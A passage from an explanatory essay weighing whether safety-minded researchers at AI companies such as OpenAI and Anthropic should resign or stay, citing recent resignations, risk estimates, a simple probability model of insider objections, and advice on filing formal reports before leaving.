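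Two senior colleagues, Samuel Marks and Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with parts of what he said, and stayed. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people. Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better. Nolan points out that these models can also do more harm when they don't. Anthropic's main answer to people who want it to stop even if other companies don't is in its scaling policy, published before Coxon left.

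David Robinson had worked much closer to OpenAI's launch process. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches over three and a half years, and blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic* in October, he argued that OpenAI looks for problems after release and then improves its safeguards, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures", and that those failures grow as the models become more capable. (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the passage.)

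Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. Much of that would consist of rules and structures, which could still help despite his complaint about culture. But his complaint suggests that a company rushing from launch to launch will tend to treat them as obstacles. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring, and making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage.

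In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to quit. One argument for leaving is that skilled people speed up the work they are worried about, even when their own job is safety. Their presence may also reassure customers and politicians more than it should. Outsiders also have good reason to believe someone who has given up a large salary to deliver a warning.

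The case for staying at a company is that someone inside has to object to dangerous decisions. Suppose ten safety-minded employees would object to a dangerous launch, and each independently has a 5% chance of stopping it. Together they have a 40% chance. If five resign and the company replaces them with people who wouldn't object, the chance falls to 23%. But if each has only a 0.5% chance, the same resignations reduce the total from about 5% to 2.5%, and the five might do more good working for a regulator or an outside evaluator.

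The dispute depends heavily on how much influence insiders have, which varies by company and job. When researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the launch. That supports staying, at least for people who run the tests that executives look at. The employees who emailed about monitoring in the spring did not get a similar result. Someone who writes the safety report for a launch may have less power over it than someone who must approve it.

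Employees can also speak publicly while keeping their jobs, as Hubinger and Marks did, but not everyone can count on that. Colleagues of the three people OpenAI fired can't easily tell whether they were fired for speaking out or for mishandling information, and some will assume it was for speaking out.

An engineer who plans to resign over a specific danger should usually file a formal report first. The report gives the company one more chance to act, and under SB 53 a qualifying report has to reach the directors. It also leaves a dated record for whoever takes over the problem. After resigning, the engineer can no longer check whether anyone fixed it.
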